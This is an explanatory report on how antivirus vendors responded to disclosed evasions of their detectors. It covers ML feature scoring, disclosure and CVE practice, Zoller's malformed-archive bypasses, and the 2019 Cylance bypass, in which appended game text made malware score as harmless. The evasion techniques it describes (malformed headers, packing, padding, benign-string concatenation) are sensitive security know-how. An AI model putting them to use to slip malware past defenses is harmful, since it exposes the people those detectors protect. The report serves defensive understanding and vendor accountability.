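# How security vendors handled disclosed bypasses of their machine-learning detectors

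## How learned detectors work and how flaws in them are reported

A learned detector is a security control that bases its verdict on a model trained on examples, not on hand-written rules alone. Antivirus products use learned detectors to classify files, email filters use them to classify messages, and phones use them to check whether a face belongs to the owner. Researchers have found ways to make some of these models give wrong verdicts repeatedly, and have told the vendors. Some vendors retrained the model, while others denied that there was anything to fix. They disagree about whether such an evasion is a flaw in the product, as a bug in its code would be, and if so, who has to fix it.

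### From a file to a verdict

In a 2019 notice to its sales partners, BlackBerry Cylance, whose antivirus product researchers bypassed that year, described the first steps in checking a program file. A parser reads the file's internal structure and extracts measurable properties, called features, which a mathematical algorithm then analyzes. In a design like this, the algorithm receives only a list of numbers, so a property that the parser does not measure has no effect on the outcome.

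Vendors rarely publish their feature lists, but a public research dataset gives a fair idea of what they contain. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) turns each Windows program into 2,568 numbers. Some are simple, such as the file's size or its entropy (how random its bytes look). Others come from a search for 76 strings and string patterns that hint at what the program does, or from the file's digital signature, including whether the certificate is self-signed. Another 88 track parsing errors and warnings, because many malicious programs do not parse cleanly.

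Joyce and colleagues trained a model on about 2.6 million files, half malicious and half harmless. They used LightGBM, a standard learning program that builds a long series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. They labeled a file malicious if at least five unrelated antivirus products flagged it on a later rescan, and harmless if none did. Nobody wrote down what makes a program malicious, so when such a model gets a file wrong, there is usually no faulty line of code for the vendor to find and correct.

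The model gives each new file a score. Elastic's *Malicious File* covers alerts from one of the company's security products, in which the score runs from 0 to 1 and appears next to the model's version number. If the score is at or above a threshold, the product labels the file "malicious" and blocks it. Otherwise, the file passes.

### The threshold and the two kinds of error

A detector can go wrong in two directions, and each has its own rate:

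- false negative rate = malicious files that pass ÷ all malicious files
- false positive rate = harmless files that the detector flags ÷ all harmless files

Suppose a model gives five harmless files scores of 0.02, 0.10, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.70, and five malicious files scores of 0.40, 0.65, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.99. The error rates depend on where the vendor sets the threshold.

| Threshold | False positive rate | False negative rate |
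|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.50 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.75 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

No threshold brings both error rates to zero, because one harmless file scores higher than two of the malicious ones. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the vendor has to change the scores by using a different model or different features.

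The model of Joyce and colleagues caught 94.48% of the malicious files in their test set at a false positive rate of 1%. The set had 303,000 files of each kind, so the model missed roughly 16,700 malicious files and flagged roughly 3,030 harmless ones. Harmless files vastly outnumber malicious ones on an ordinary network, and a company that scanned a million of them would get 10,000 false alarms at that rate. Joyce and colleagues note that many detection tasks need a rate below 0.1%. Reaching that rate with the same model requires a higher threshold, which makes it miss more malware. Vendors therefore know when they ship a learned detector that it will miss some malicious files, and this is a large part of why they and researchers disagree about what a bypass proves.

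Some vendors let customers adjust how aggressively the detector blocks programs. Administrators of Microsoft's Defender antivirus can choose from a range of blocking levels, according to the help page *Specify the cloud protection level*. The high levels detect more aggressively but are more likely to produce false positives. The highest level, "zero tolerance", blocks every unknown program, including harmless ones.

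An error rate also holds only for files like those in the test. Joyce and colleagues set aside 6,315 malicious files that had initially escaped all of the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with many products at once. None had been built to defeat the model they were testing, which did not exist yet. On the ordinary test set, the model scored a randomly chosen malicious file above a randomly chosen harmless one 99.7% of the time. With the evasive files, this fell to 95.4%, so the model ordered pairs wrongly about fifteen times as often. Joyce and colleagues think even this measure overstates the model's performance, since harmless files far outnumber malicious ones in the comparison with the evasive files.

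### The layers around the model

Few products rely on a single model. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) described tiers of models and automation that examine a file before reaching a verdict, and the company's current documentation describes them in more detail. On the device, Microsoft runs a set of small models that return a verdict within milliseconds. The device also uses heuristic rules, which look for traits that known malware shares, and an emulator, which runs the file in a simulated environment to expose packed code. If these don't settle whether the file is malicious, the device sends a description of it to the cloud service, which Microsoft says often answers within milliseconds. In harder cases, the device holds the file back and uploads it. Larger models then examine its full contents, and the cloud service can also run it in a sandbox, an isolated machine, and classify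 its behavior.

Two other layers, signatures and behavior rules, need no machine learning. A signature is a pattern that the vendor adds to recognize one known item or trick. Behavior rules apply after a program has started and block sequences of actions that the vendor has defined in advance. The cloud service also runs reputation lookups, which check whether a file, address or domain already has a bad record.

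The layers complicate any claim to have bypassed "the product". *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), a report on a 2022 expert workshop, distinguishes the "AI model", which is only the set of parameters that training produces, from the "AI system", which also includes the preprocessing software, logical rules and hardware around it. A researcher may be right that the model scores a malicious program as harmless, and the vendor may also be right that a behavior rule would have stopped the program once it ran.

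The layers also let a vendor change the verdict without changing the model. A respondent in the Elastic forum thread *Getting crazy with nnotes.dll* explained that, in some versions of Elastic's product, a matching signature can set the reported score to 1.0 regardless of what the model calculated. Someone who retests a bypass and gets a score of 1.0 therefore cannot tell from the score alone whether the vendor has retrained the model.

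### Where the model runs

A model can run on the customer's machine, in the vendor's cloud, or both, and its location largely determines how fast the vendor can change it. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes a slow route, in which models on the device ship only with a new release of the sensor, the program that CrowdStrike installs on each machine. CrowdStrike tests each release, then gives it to its own staff, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers may also choose to stay one or two releases behind, so a retrained model can exist for some time before it protects a given machine.

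CrowdStrike delivered behavior rules faster, by sending them directly from the cloud to the sensors. It wrote the review because a faulty rule update sent this way crashed Windows machines on July 19, 2024. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Such failures give vendors reason not to push every change out at once.

Vendors can make changes in the cloud even faster. Microsoft says that ordinary signature updates can take hours to prepare and deliver, while its cloud service can deliver the same protection in seconds. In 2019, BlackBerry Cylance corrected its cloud scoring before it released the new version for customers' machines.

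Where the model runs also affects whether outsiders can see that it has changed. A new release on the device carries a version number, and a researcher who has kept the old copy can compare the two. A vendor can change a cloud model without customers seeing any record of it, and the person who found a bypass may see only that it no longer works.

### What happens to a report

The usual way to report a modification that gets many different malicious programs past a learned detector is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The *CERT Guide to CVD* describes this as gathering information from finders, coordinating its exchange among those affected, and then disclosing the flaw and its mitigations, including to the public. The guide's publisher, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated such disclosures since 1988. Besides the coordinator, the parties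 in CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* are the finder, the reporter (often the same person), the vendor and the deployer, who is usually the customer. A coordinator joins only when needed, for instance when several vendors share a flaw.

Someone who finds a flaw starts with the vendor's disclosure policy, which should explain where to send a report and what testing the vendor allows. Five organizations from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, most of them government agencies, describe current good practice in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. They suggest that the vendor acknowledge the report within, for example, two or three business days, then assess how much risk the flaw poses. The parties keep the flaw confidential under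 an embargo while the vendor works on a fix. The five organizations want embargoes long enough to develop and test the fix but warn against long ones, since attackers may find the same flaw independently and each additional participant raises the chance of a leak.

The vendor then develops a fix and ideally shares it with the finder to confirm that it works. For ordinary software, the fix is a patch. Musser and colleagues point out that "patching" a model may mean retraining it, which may be expensive and worsen its performance on ordinary inputs, and that sometimes patching may not be feasible. They expected vendors to focus more on reducing the risk and less on removing the flaw.

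The vendor then publishes an advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw, its severity and what customers should do. CISA and its partners want everyone to be able to read advisories without a login, and they ask vendors to avoid silent fixes. They cite CERT/CC, which says customers are far less likely to install an update if the vendor has not mentioned the flaw it fixes.

An advisory normally carries a CVE ID, a public identifier used worldwide to track one vulnerability in a product. Organizations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) can assign these IDs, and many of them are vendors that cover their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, 2026, give the first opportunity to assign an ID to the CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the vendor. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or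 does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising organization called a Root must judge whether a vulnerability exists. If it finds one, it must direct another CNA to assign the ID, again within 72 hours. If the flaw is still confidential and the vendor sees no vulnerability, the finder has to go through a dispute procedure instead, so a vendor's refusal is harder to overturn before publication.

A CNA can mark a published CVE record as disputed, with an explanation, or reject it. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-0866 REJECTED* (2026), CERT/CC reserved that ID in January 2026 and rejected it in March, after deciding that the reported technique was a form of obfuscation and bypassed no security control. Flaws in products that exist only as hosted services can also receive CVE IDs, and their records carry a special tag.

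Several other labels can accompany a report. CERT/CC publishes advisories called vulnerability notes, numbered with the prefix VU#, and a note may exist without a CVE ID. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates technical severity from 0 to 10. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a catalog of general kinds of flaw. CIRCL's *CWE-693 Protection Mechanism Failure*, for example, describes a category for products that lack a sufficient defense against directed attacks or use one incorrectly, and lists under it a 2025 flaw in Windows graphics code that has its own CVE ID. According to CIRCL, a Luxembourg response center, another category in its database had 216 vulnerabilities attached to it in November 2026. A matching CWE category shows that people recognize a kind of flaw but does not establish that a particular product has it.

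Finally, the vendor may pay the finder a bounty. That decision depends on the bug bounty scope, the written rules on which kinds of report the vendor accepts and pays for. The decision on a bounty need not match the decision on a CVE ID.

### The reactions to compare

A vendor can combine several of these reactions, and some have changed course along the way.

- Retraining: the vendor trains a new version of the model, so that the scores themselves change.
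- Signature: the vendor adds a pattern for the reported item or trick and leaves the model alone.
- Silent fix: the vendor closes the flaw without an advisory, an identifier or credit to the finder.
- Dispute: the vendor contests the finding, its reach, or the claim that it is a vulnerability at all.
- Identifier: the vendor accepts or refuses a CVE ID for the bypass.
- Bounty: the vendor pays for the report or declares it out of scope.

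## Missed samples, parser evasions and reusable model bypasses

Researchers and vendors use the word "bypass" for failures that call for quite different repairs. If one piece of malware slips past an antivirus product, the vendor may need only a new signature. A method that hides almost any malware from the same product is a larger problem. Three terms keep the failures apart:

- A missed sample is one malicious item that a detector fails to flag, with no general method behind the failure.
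- A parser evasion is an input malformed so that the product's file-reading code cannot examine its contents.
- A reusable model bypass is a repeatable change that makes a learned detector pass many different malicious items.

A parser evasion keeps malicious content from reaching the part of the product that gives the verdict, so it works whether that part is a model or hand-written rules. In a reusable model bypass, the parser works correctly but the model gives the wrong score.

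### Three tests

To test whether a bypass method works on many files, a researcher takes malicious files that the detector already catches, makes the same change to each, and counts how many now pass. The changed files must still work as malware, since a broken virus that passes isn't evidence of a successful bypass. A missed sample provides no method to apply to other files.

A vendor can detect a missed sample by adding one signature for that file. For a parser evasion, a signature for the malicious content does not help, because the product cannot reach the content to compare it. The vendor can sometimes write a signature for the malformation instead, provided that harmless files do not share it. For a reusable model bypass, a signature can detect the exact material that the researcher added, but it fails if an attacker can find other material with the same effect on the score.

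Parser evasions usually have a discrete defect that an engineer can locate, change and test, such as code that misreads one field of an archive's header. A missed sample may not have one, since every learned detector misses some files at whatever threshold the vendor chooses. A reusable model bypass usually has none, because the cause lies in what the model learned from all its examples together.

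| Failure | Works on many items? | Would one signature close it? | Discrete defect to repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed sample | No | Yes | Usually not |
| Parser evasion | Yes | Only if it recognizes the malformation | Yes |
| Reusable model bypass | Yes | Rarely | Usually not |

The tests classify failures by how they work and what would fix them, but not by whether they are vulnerabilities. Vendors have disagreed about whether even parser evasions are vulnerabilities, although an engineer can identify the faulty code.

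### Zoller's case for treating evasions as vulnerabilities

In 2009 the security researcher Thierry Zoller published a series of advisories about archives that an ordinary user could open but antivirus engines could not. He explained his reasoning in one about ClamAV, an open-source antivirus engine that many mail servers use. Zoller (2009), in *[TZO-05-2009] Clamav 0.94 and below*, conceded that the effect on a personal computer might be low, because the antivirus program inspects the contents once the user extracts them. On an email gateway, which scans messages before they reach anyone's computer, nobody extracts the archive, so the malware passes uninspected. The same is true of file servers and databases.

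Vendors often compared such an archive to one with a password, which a scanner cannot read either. Zoller answered that a scanner recognizes a password-protected archive and can mark it as unscanned, and that a company can block all such files. With a malformed archive, the scanner typically gives no warning. He also argued that fixing some evasions requires a new version of the engine, which takes longer to reach customers than new signatures do. He did not think that the existence of hundreds of ways to get past antivirus products made any one of them less of a problem.

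He argued that behavioral analysis would not catch the malware because the engine cannot read the content. That argument holds for a gateway, where nothing runs, but is less convincing for a personal computer, where behavior rules apply once the extracted program starts.

Dubrovin (2009), in *Re*, a reply on the Bugtraq mailing list, disagreed, arguing that antivirus software generally offers no preventive protection, so failing to detect something that is not malware, or malware in a form that nobody has used in real attacks, is not a vulnerability. The vendor can add signatures for the researcher's test files, "and that's how it works". On this view, every evasion is a missed sample. Zoller (2009), in *Re[2]: Update*, replied that the test files contained malware that the products already recognized. If so, the vendors had the signatures they needed, and the malformed archive stopped the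 engine from applying them. Zoller did not answer the objection that nobody was yet using malware in this form. Attackers were emailing malware in such archives in November 2019, according to SecurityWeek's *Antivirus Vendors Patch Bug First Discovered 10 Years Ago*.

This exchange began with a dispute over IBM's Proventia security products. By Zoller's account, IBM told him in April 2009 that other components of Proventia prevented the evasion and that he had tested a part the company never deployed alone. It declined to name the components or send him a log. On May 22 it reported that two Proventia products were susceptible after all. IBM gave a fix for its own engine low priority because that engine ran on desktops, where the product would detect the malware on extraction. But one of the two susceptible products was a network device. A vendor may be right that another layer would stop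 an attack, but in this case IBM's own testing contradicted the claim.

Other vendors gave Zoller little trouble that spring. ClamAV's developers confirmed his report within four days, fixed the flaw in their next release and credited him in the list of changes. Zoller (2009), in *[TZO-08-2009] Bitdefender generic bypass/evasion*, reported a malformed CAB archive to Bitdefender, a Romanian antivirus company, on April 13, and the company replied the next day that an automatic update had already fixed the problem. Zoller rated its reaction "good", although it had no CVE ID for the flaw.

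### The 2019 dispute with Bitdefender

Ten years later, Zoller tested the products again and found that malformed archives still got past many of them. He says some of the flaws were ones that vendors had patched years before. This time his dealings with Bitdefender went badly. Most of what is public about them comes from a timeline that Zoller published in *[TZO-04-2020] Bitdefender Generic Malformed Archive Bypass (BZ2)* (2020), which quotes the company's messages at length, though Zoller chose what to quote.

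On October 18, 2019, Zoller submitted a bypass through a bug bounty platform whose terms required him to keep it secret whether or not the vendor recognized the flaw. Three days later Bitdefender validated the report and, he writes, assigned it CVE-2019-17095. By October 23 the company had sent out a fix and asked him to check it. When the two sides then discussed a bounty, a Bitdefender representative thought the report had earned one because it was not the usual "undetected sample" but a case of "exploiting a vulnerability to bypass the engines". The representative was distinguishing parser evasions from missed samples, and counted Zoller's report as a vulnerability.

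After Zoller sent more bypasses, the company changed its position. On October 28 it put its unpackers, the code that opens archives, temporarily out of scope while it reviewed the whole class of attack. On November 5 it told him that bypasses made by corrupting archive headers were "not and will not be rewardable", and that for now it was treating them as "won't fix". On November 26 it wrote that his reports were valid but that it would not treat them as vulnerabilities. It said it might fix individual cases but would not develop a generic fix. It also withdrew three CVE IDs, which it said "may have been issued a bit too rashly". The same day, it paid him a bounty for his earlier reports.

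By then Zoller had taken a new report, about the BZ2 archive format, outside the platform and its secrecy terms. He asked about it on November 14, December 2 and December 6 and got no reply. On December 12 he noticed that Bitdefender had silently fixed the flaw, without publishing an advisory or crediting him. When he complained, a representative answered that the company opposed silent patching and had always given credit where it was due, but that the two sides disagreed on "whether this is a vuln or not". On December 16 Bitdefender promised to credit him in its hall of fame and on Twitter.

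Bitdefender still issued no advisory. Zoller (2020), in *[TZO-18-2020]*, a later notice about the GZIP format, quotes its reason: "Given that we're not treating them as vulns, they won't receive an advisory". Zoller warned that some of the fixes might need program updates that the automatic updater could not fetch, and without an advisory, administrators had no reason to look for them. Companies that licensed Bitdefender's engine for their own products also had no public notice to pass on.

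Zoller's timeline lists CVE-2019-17095 for the archive bypass, but the public record for that number, from Bitdefender (2019), describes a different flaw. That flaw let an attacker run commands on Bitdefender BOX 2, a home network device, and the record credits three researchers at Cisco Talos. Bitdefender reserved the number on October 2, before Zoller's first report, and published the record on January 27, 2020. The company may have given Zoller a number that it also used for the other flaw, or he may have copied the wrong one. His timeline has other errors, including a message from December 2019 that he dates to 2020. The number therefore does not prove that the archive bypass ever had a CVE ID, although the message he quotes about "the 3 CVEs" suggests that Bitdefender had set some aside.

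Bitdefender does not appear to have published its own account of the dispute. Its general disclosure policy invites reports on its products and defines a security advisory as a message with vulnerability information intended to reduce risk. This definition is consistent with Bitdefender's reasoning that a flaw it does not call a vulnerability needs no advisory. SecurityWeek also covered the dispute, but attributes its statements about Bitdefender to Zoller.

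By the three tests, the archives were parser evasions. Zoller could put any malware inside them, and Bitdefender fixed the problem by changing how its engine handled them, not by adding signatures for each piece of malware. The company's refusal of a "generic fix" does point to a real difficulty, since an archive format has many header fields and an engine may mishandle each of them separately. In January 2020 Zoller published three more advisories about Bitdefender and the RAR format alone, *[TZO-07-2020] Bitdefender Generic Malformed Archive Bypass (RAR HOST_OS)* (2020), *[TZO-09-2020]* (2020) and *[TZO-10-2020]* (2020), each about a different field. The vendor can repair each flaw but cannot easily tell when it has found them all. Vendors of learned detectors face the same uncertainty, and they usually have no faulty line of code to start from.

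### How other vendors classified similar flaws

Zoller reported malformed archives to several other vendors in the same months. ESET fixed its unpacker under coordinated disclosure, according to Zoller (2020), in *[TZO-03-2020] ESET Generic Malformed Archive Bypass (ZIP Compression Information)*. Kaspersky said in a statement quoted by SecurityWeek that it had fixed three bugs in its ZIP-handling component, and acknowledged that attackers could have used them to get around its scans. Both companies credited Zoller.

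Avast's case has the CVE ID CVE-2020-9399. Zoller (2020), in *[TZO-23-2020]*, quotes the company as saying that it released the fix in its virus definitions, which carried an updated unpacker. Vendors normally use virus definitions to deliver signatures, so the use of definitions to deliver a fix does not show whether a vendor added a signature or repaired its code.

Avira, a German vendor, at first declined the reports. According to Zoller (2020), in *[TZO-01-2020] AVIRA Generic Malformed Container bypass (ISO)*, the company compared the archives to password-protected ones and said that its engine deliberately returns a warning instead of extracting corrupted archives, leaving the next step to whoever built the engine into a product. It added that its consumer products could safely skip such archives because they scanned the contents on extraction. After Zoller contacted the company's chief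 technology officer, Avira changed the engine and announced on December 4, 2019, that it had added "the feature".

Avira refused to change its engine to handle another case, in which a modified ZIP header made the engine treat an unencrypted archive as encrypted. According to Zoller (2020), in *[TZO-13-2020]*, Avira's reasons were that the attack was very unlikely, that customers should not rely on a gateway without also protecting each computer, and that its email product blocked encrypted attachments by default. Zoller replied that many companies switch that setting off because their staff send encrypted files, and that they often buy gateway and desktop protection from different vendors. He estimated that the default blocking would not apply in 95% of cases but cited no data, and Avira gave no figure for how unlikely the attack was. Judging by the title of Zoller's advisory, Avast's CVE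 ID appears to concern the same ZIP field, so the two vendors may have classified nearly the same flaw in opposite ways.

Cisco gave a CVE ID to an inspection flaw that it had found in its own testing. AUSCERT's *Multiple Cisco Products Snort FTP Inspection Bypass Vulnerability* (2023) reprints Cisco's advisory on the flaw, which affected Snort, an engine that inspects network traffic for attacks. A remote attacker could send specially crafted traffic past the module that handles FTP, a file transfer protocol, and deliver a malicious payload. Cisco knew of no attacks that used the flaw and could have fixed it silently, but it published CVE-2023-20071 with a list of the affected products and fixed releases.

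In 2019, a vendor that Zoller does not name told him that evasions are not vulnerabilities because they do not harm a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Under the same scoring system, Cisco did find such harm in a failed inspection. It rated the Snort flaw 5.8 out of 10, with a low loss of integrity and no loss of confidentiality or availability.

CVE-2023-20071 fits the definition of a parser evasion much better than that of a model bypass, except that the input is network traffic, not a file. The vulnerability database GCVE (2023) lists it under CWE-1039, a category for automated recognition mechanisms, "such as machine learning", that do not properly handle inputs modified to mislead them. But Cisco traced the flaw to the FTP module and mentioned no trained model. OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-20071* shows that the category was added to the record only on January 25, 2024, almost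 three months after publication. A search for CWE-1039 will therefore turn up cases that have little to do with machine learning.

In 2026 the researcher Christopher Aziz reported a ZIP file whose header misstates how the contents are compressed. About 60 of 63 antivirus engines failed to detect malware hidden this way in tests roughly a week after disclosure, according to Malwarebytes' *Zombie ZIP method can fool antivirus during the first scan* (2026). Cisco confirmed that ClamAV could not scan such a file, but treated this as a "hardening suggestion" for future releases rather than a vulnerability. Its statement appears in CERT/CC's *Retraction of "Antivirus and Endpoint Detection and Response Archive Scanning Engines"* (2026), and none of the other 28 vendors listed there supplied one.

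CERT/CC first believed that the extraction tools built into Windows and Linux could open the file. When further tests showed that no standard tool could, it retracted its note and rejected the CVE ID it had reserved, CVE-2026-0866. An attacker would need a special program on the victim's machine to recover the malware. Zoller's archives, by contrast, opened normally for the recipient. A parser evasion therefore shows a failure in the scanner when the recipient's ordinary software can read a file that the scanner cannot.

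### Hard cases

A repacked virus can be either a missed sample or a reusable model bypass. A packer is a tool that compresses or encrypts a program and adds code to restore it when it runs, so the file looks different but behaves the same. In *PolyPack*, Oberheide, Bailey and Jahanian describe packers as a long-standing way around signature-based engines. They propose a service that runs a program through many packers and tests the results against several antivirus engines to find the packer that evades them best. If a researcher repacks one virus and a detector misses it, that is a missed sample, and the vendor can fix it with a signature for the new file. If the same packer gets many known viruses past a machine-learning detector, that is a reusable model bypass. The vendor could write a signature for the packer itself, but that signature would also flag harmless programs that use the same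 packer. Repacking is not a parser evasion, because the file is not malformed, although its packed contents may be hard to examine.

Padding means adding material to a program that does not affect how it runs. Padding that works on half of all samples is a reusable model bypass, since the definition requires it to work on many items, not all. An attacker who can test files against the product in advance can keep the ones that pass. The researcher still has to show that the padding caused files to pass. If a detector catches 950 of 1,000 malicious files, and 525 of the 1,000 pass after padding, the padding may account for only 475 of them, because 50 were already passing. It is cleaner to test only files that the detector caught before padding.

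The category of the padding example can also depend on why the padding works. If the added material shifts the file's features toward those of harmless programs, the fault is in the model and no single repair is available. If the product reads only the first part of a large file, and the padding pushes the malicious part past that limit, the vendor has a specific defect to fix. The failure then resembles a parser evasion, even though the file is well formed. A vendor cannot tell the two causes apart from success rates alone, so it has to investigate before choosing between retraining the model and changing the code.

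A trick that works on many files is a reusable model bypass, even if it works on only one version of the model. Attackers can use it for as long as customers run that version, which can be a while for models on the device. CrowdStrike, for instance, lets customers stay one or two releases behind. A researcher should therefore name the version tested, and a vendor that answers "fixed in the current version" should say which customers have it. If a trick stops working after retraining, the vendor has not necessarily found its cause, because retraining changes many scores at once and may defeat the trick by accident. If the trick keeps working through several retrained versions, the cause more likely lies in something those versions share, such as the features or the training data, so the vendor has fewer places to look for a repair.

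## The dispute over the 2019 Cylance bypass

In July 2019 Skylight Cyber, a security firm in Sydney, announced that one simple change got most malware past BlackBerry Cylance's antivirus software. The researchers added text from a popular game to malicious programs, which still ran, and Cylance's neural network gave that text so much weight that it usually rated the programs harmless. Cylance never denied that the bypass worked, but the two sides disagreed about how widely it applied and how hard it would be to fix.

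In *The Groundhog Is Dead*, McClurg (2016), then a Cylance vice president, called the company's machine-learning engine "future-proof" and predicted that it would stay effective as attackers changed their methods. According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), Cylance retrained its model only about every six months, and customers could skip the new versions.

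### From the blog post to the vulnerability note

Cylance already had a bug bounty program for outside reports. Cylance (2018) described two ordinary software flaws that the company had fixed, thanked the outsiders who had worked with it on them, and invited others to use the program. Skylight Cyber did not contact Cylance before publishing *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) on Thursday, July 18, though its chief executive, Adi Ashkenazy, had already spoken to Vice. Cylance learned of the bypass that day.

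In SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, Ashkenazy explained that he and his colleague Shahar Zini "did not consider this to be a software vulnerability, rather a passive bypass". He told Integris, an IT company with Cylance customers, that Skylight would have reported a software vulnerability, and that it had held back the details needed to build the bypass. Cylance called the problem a vulnerability in its notice a few days later. Skylight had relied on the narrow definition that vendors defend in most disputes of this kind, so Cylance had no time to prepare a fix.

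BlackBerry Cylance (2019) first responded with a short statement that same Thursday, according to SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution by masking malware*. The company confirmed the problem, said it had found a solution, and promised an automatic hotfix within days to all customers running current versions.

On Sunday, July 21, Cylance added that the bypass was "not a universal bypass as reported" but a technique that got past one of the product's anti-malware components "in certain circumstances". It said it had already corrected the scoring in its cloud and would release a new agent, the program on each customer's machine, in the next few days. SecurityWeek headlined its report on the reply *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass*. Two days later Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, accepted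 the finding but called the way Skylight had disclosed it "completely irresponsible".

The hotfix did not reach everyone automatically. BD, a medical device maker, ran CylancePROTECT on workstations in at least nine of its product lines. In its *Product Security Bulletin for CylancePROTECT® Bypass Vulnerability*, BD said that it was still validating Cylance's fix and that customers who managed their own patches had to install version 2.0.1534 or later.

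CERT/CC published vulnerability note VU#489481, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass*, on August 1, 2019. The note lists Cylance as affected, gives "None" under CVE IDs without a reason, and leaves the severity fields blank. CERT/CC wrote that any product that had connected to Cylance's services since July 21 should have received the patch. That date fits the cloud correction better than the new agent, which by Cylance's account was still days away on July 21.

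Other organizations then described the bypass very differently. On August 2, CISA's *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019) warned that a remote attacker could use it to "take control of an affected system". CISA later revised the alert to say only that an attacker could bypass detection, which is more accurate because an attacker still has to deliver the malicious program and get it to run. FSTEC of Russia (2019), a state agency, entered the bypass, which had no CVE ID, in its own vulnerability database on October 9. Positive Technologies' *PT-2019-3396 · Cylance · Cylanceprotect* (2019) lists that entry with a high CVSS score of 7.6 out of 10, based on the assumption that an attack causes a complete loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

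### What the success rates measured

Skylight took 384 malicious files from online repositories and added the text to each. SecurityWeek reported that over 83% of them then got past the detector, while Vice reported about 84%. When Skylight added the same text several times over, the share rose to 88.54%, or 340 files, which its summary describes as "close to 90%". Skylight also reported that the method worked on all ten programs on a list of the most common malware for May 2019.

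The success rate of about 85% in CERT/CC's note is a reported figure, presumably from Skylight's work, and not a separate measurement. The note also gives a figure from Cylance, whose internal tests produced a "bypass creation success rate" of 50%.

| Figure | Who measured it | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Over 83% (about 84% in Vice) | Skylight | Share of 384 malicious files that passed after one addition |
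| 88.54% | Skylight | Share of the same files that passed after repeated additions |
| About 85% | Not stated by CERT/CC | Share of "malicious files tested" |
| 50% | Cylance | "Bypass creation" in internal tests, number of files unknown |

Cylance did not release enough information to reconcile the 50% figure with the others. The company may have used different malware, added the text only once, or counted a file as a success only if it also ran properly. Any of these choices could have lowered the success rate without either side making a mistake.

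Probably few of the 384 files passed before the text was added. Vice reported that their average score, on a scale from -1 (most malicious) to 1 (most harmless), rose from -0.92 to 0.63 after the change. If the product treats scores below zero as malicious, at most 8% of the files can have passed at the start, because a larger share would have raised the average above -0.92 even if every other file had scored -1. The added text therefore got at least about three-quarters of the sample past the detector.

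CERT/CC wrote that at either party's rate, an attacker would need little effort to find a version that worked. It did not try to decide which rate was correct.

### The three changes and "fully remediated"

Cylance announced three changes on July 21:

- It added controls to the parser that detect manipulated features and keep them from affecting the score.
- It strengthened the model to detect when certain features carry disproportionate weight.
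- It removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

Ashkenazy had expected a fix to take longer. He told SearchSecurity that Cylance could quickly release some kind of blacklist, which attackers would easily defeat, but that removing the bias would require selecting new features, relying much less on text, retraining the model and validating it rigorously. Ryan Permeh, Cylance's founder and chief scientist, told Vice that retraining should not take long once he knew the details. Ashkenazy replied that the bias toward games existed because the model had been wrongly flagging them, so Cylance could not easily remove it without bringing the false positives back.

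Cylance corrected its cloud scoring within three days, and the changes it announced went further than a blacklist. But the speed of the correction alone does not show that Permeh was right. Skylight had counted about 7,000 features in the model, and Cylance did not say how many it had removed. It also did not publish a false positive rate for the new version, which would have tested Ashkenazy's objection. It did not say outright whether it had retrained the model, although a model usually needs retraining after it loses some of its inputs.

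In a statement printed in the CERT/CC note, Cylance said that it had "fully remediated" the vulnerability. CERT/CC expected the patch to block the text Skylight had used and make similar tricks harder to find, but it thought the remaining features would "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It advised customers to use workarounds as well as the patch because it was unclear whether the patch stopped other easy methods.

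CERT/CC did not report testing the patched product. It argued by analogy with neural networks that recognize faces or road scenes, which researchers had already deceived in many ways. It acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes deception harder. The analogy might have failed because a modified program has to keep working, while a modified photograph only has to look right. In this case, though, adding text left the programs working, which removes much of that difficulty.

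If "the vulnerability" means only the text from one game, Cylance and CERT/CC could both be right. If Cylance meant that it had blocked the method, it needed to have someone search the new model for other material with the same effect, and to publish how long the search took and what it found. It published no such test. In its announcement, Cylance also called machine-learning models "living models" that need periodic retraining, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent fix and even harder to reconcile with McClurg's term "future-proof".

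### "Not universal"

Skylight called the bypass universal because it could apply the method to "almost any malicious executable". If "universal" means every file, Cylance was right to dispute the term, because 44 of the 384 files in Skylight's own test were still detected even after repeated additions.

However, an attacker may need only one file to pass. Suppose Cylance's 50% figure is correct, and an attacker has four different malicious programs, each with an independent chance of passing. The probability that at least one passes is 1 - 0.5⁴, or about 94%. An attacker can also buy a copy of the product, as Skylight's researchers did, and test programs in advance.

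To support its claim, Cylance needed to name the "certain circumstances" in which the bypass worked and report how often it failed outside them. It gave CERT/CC the 50% figure but never described the circumstances. They could have been narrow, such as one kind of program file, or covered half of all malware.

The word can also refer to customers. Cylance shipped the same model to many machines, so a file that passed on one would normally pass on any other with the same version and settings. HiddenLayer, a company founded by three former Cylance employees, later wrote that the bypass made it possible to produce files that could "infect every Cylance customer". That claim is much broader than "certain circumstances", and the founders were in a position to know. But HiddenLayer sells protection for AI models and uses the episode to introduce itself to buyers. It gives no data and refers to "attackers",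 although researchers developed the publicly known bypass. BD said it had no reports of anyone exploiting the flaw on its products.

### "Only one component"

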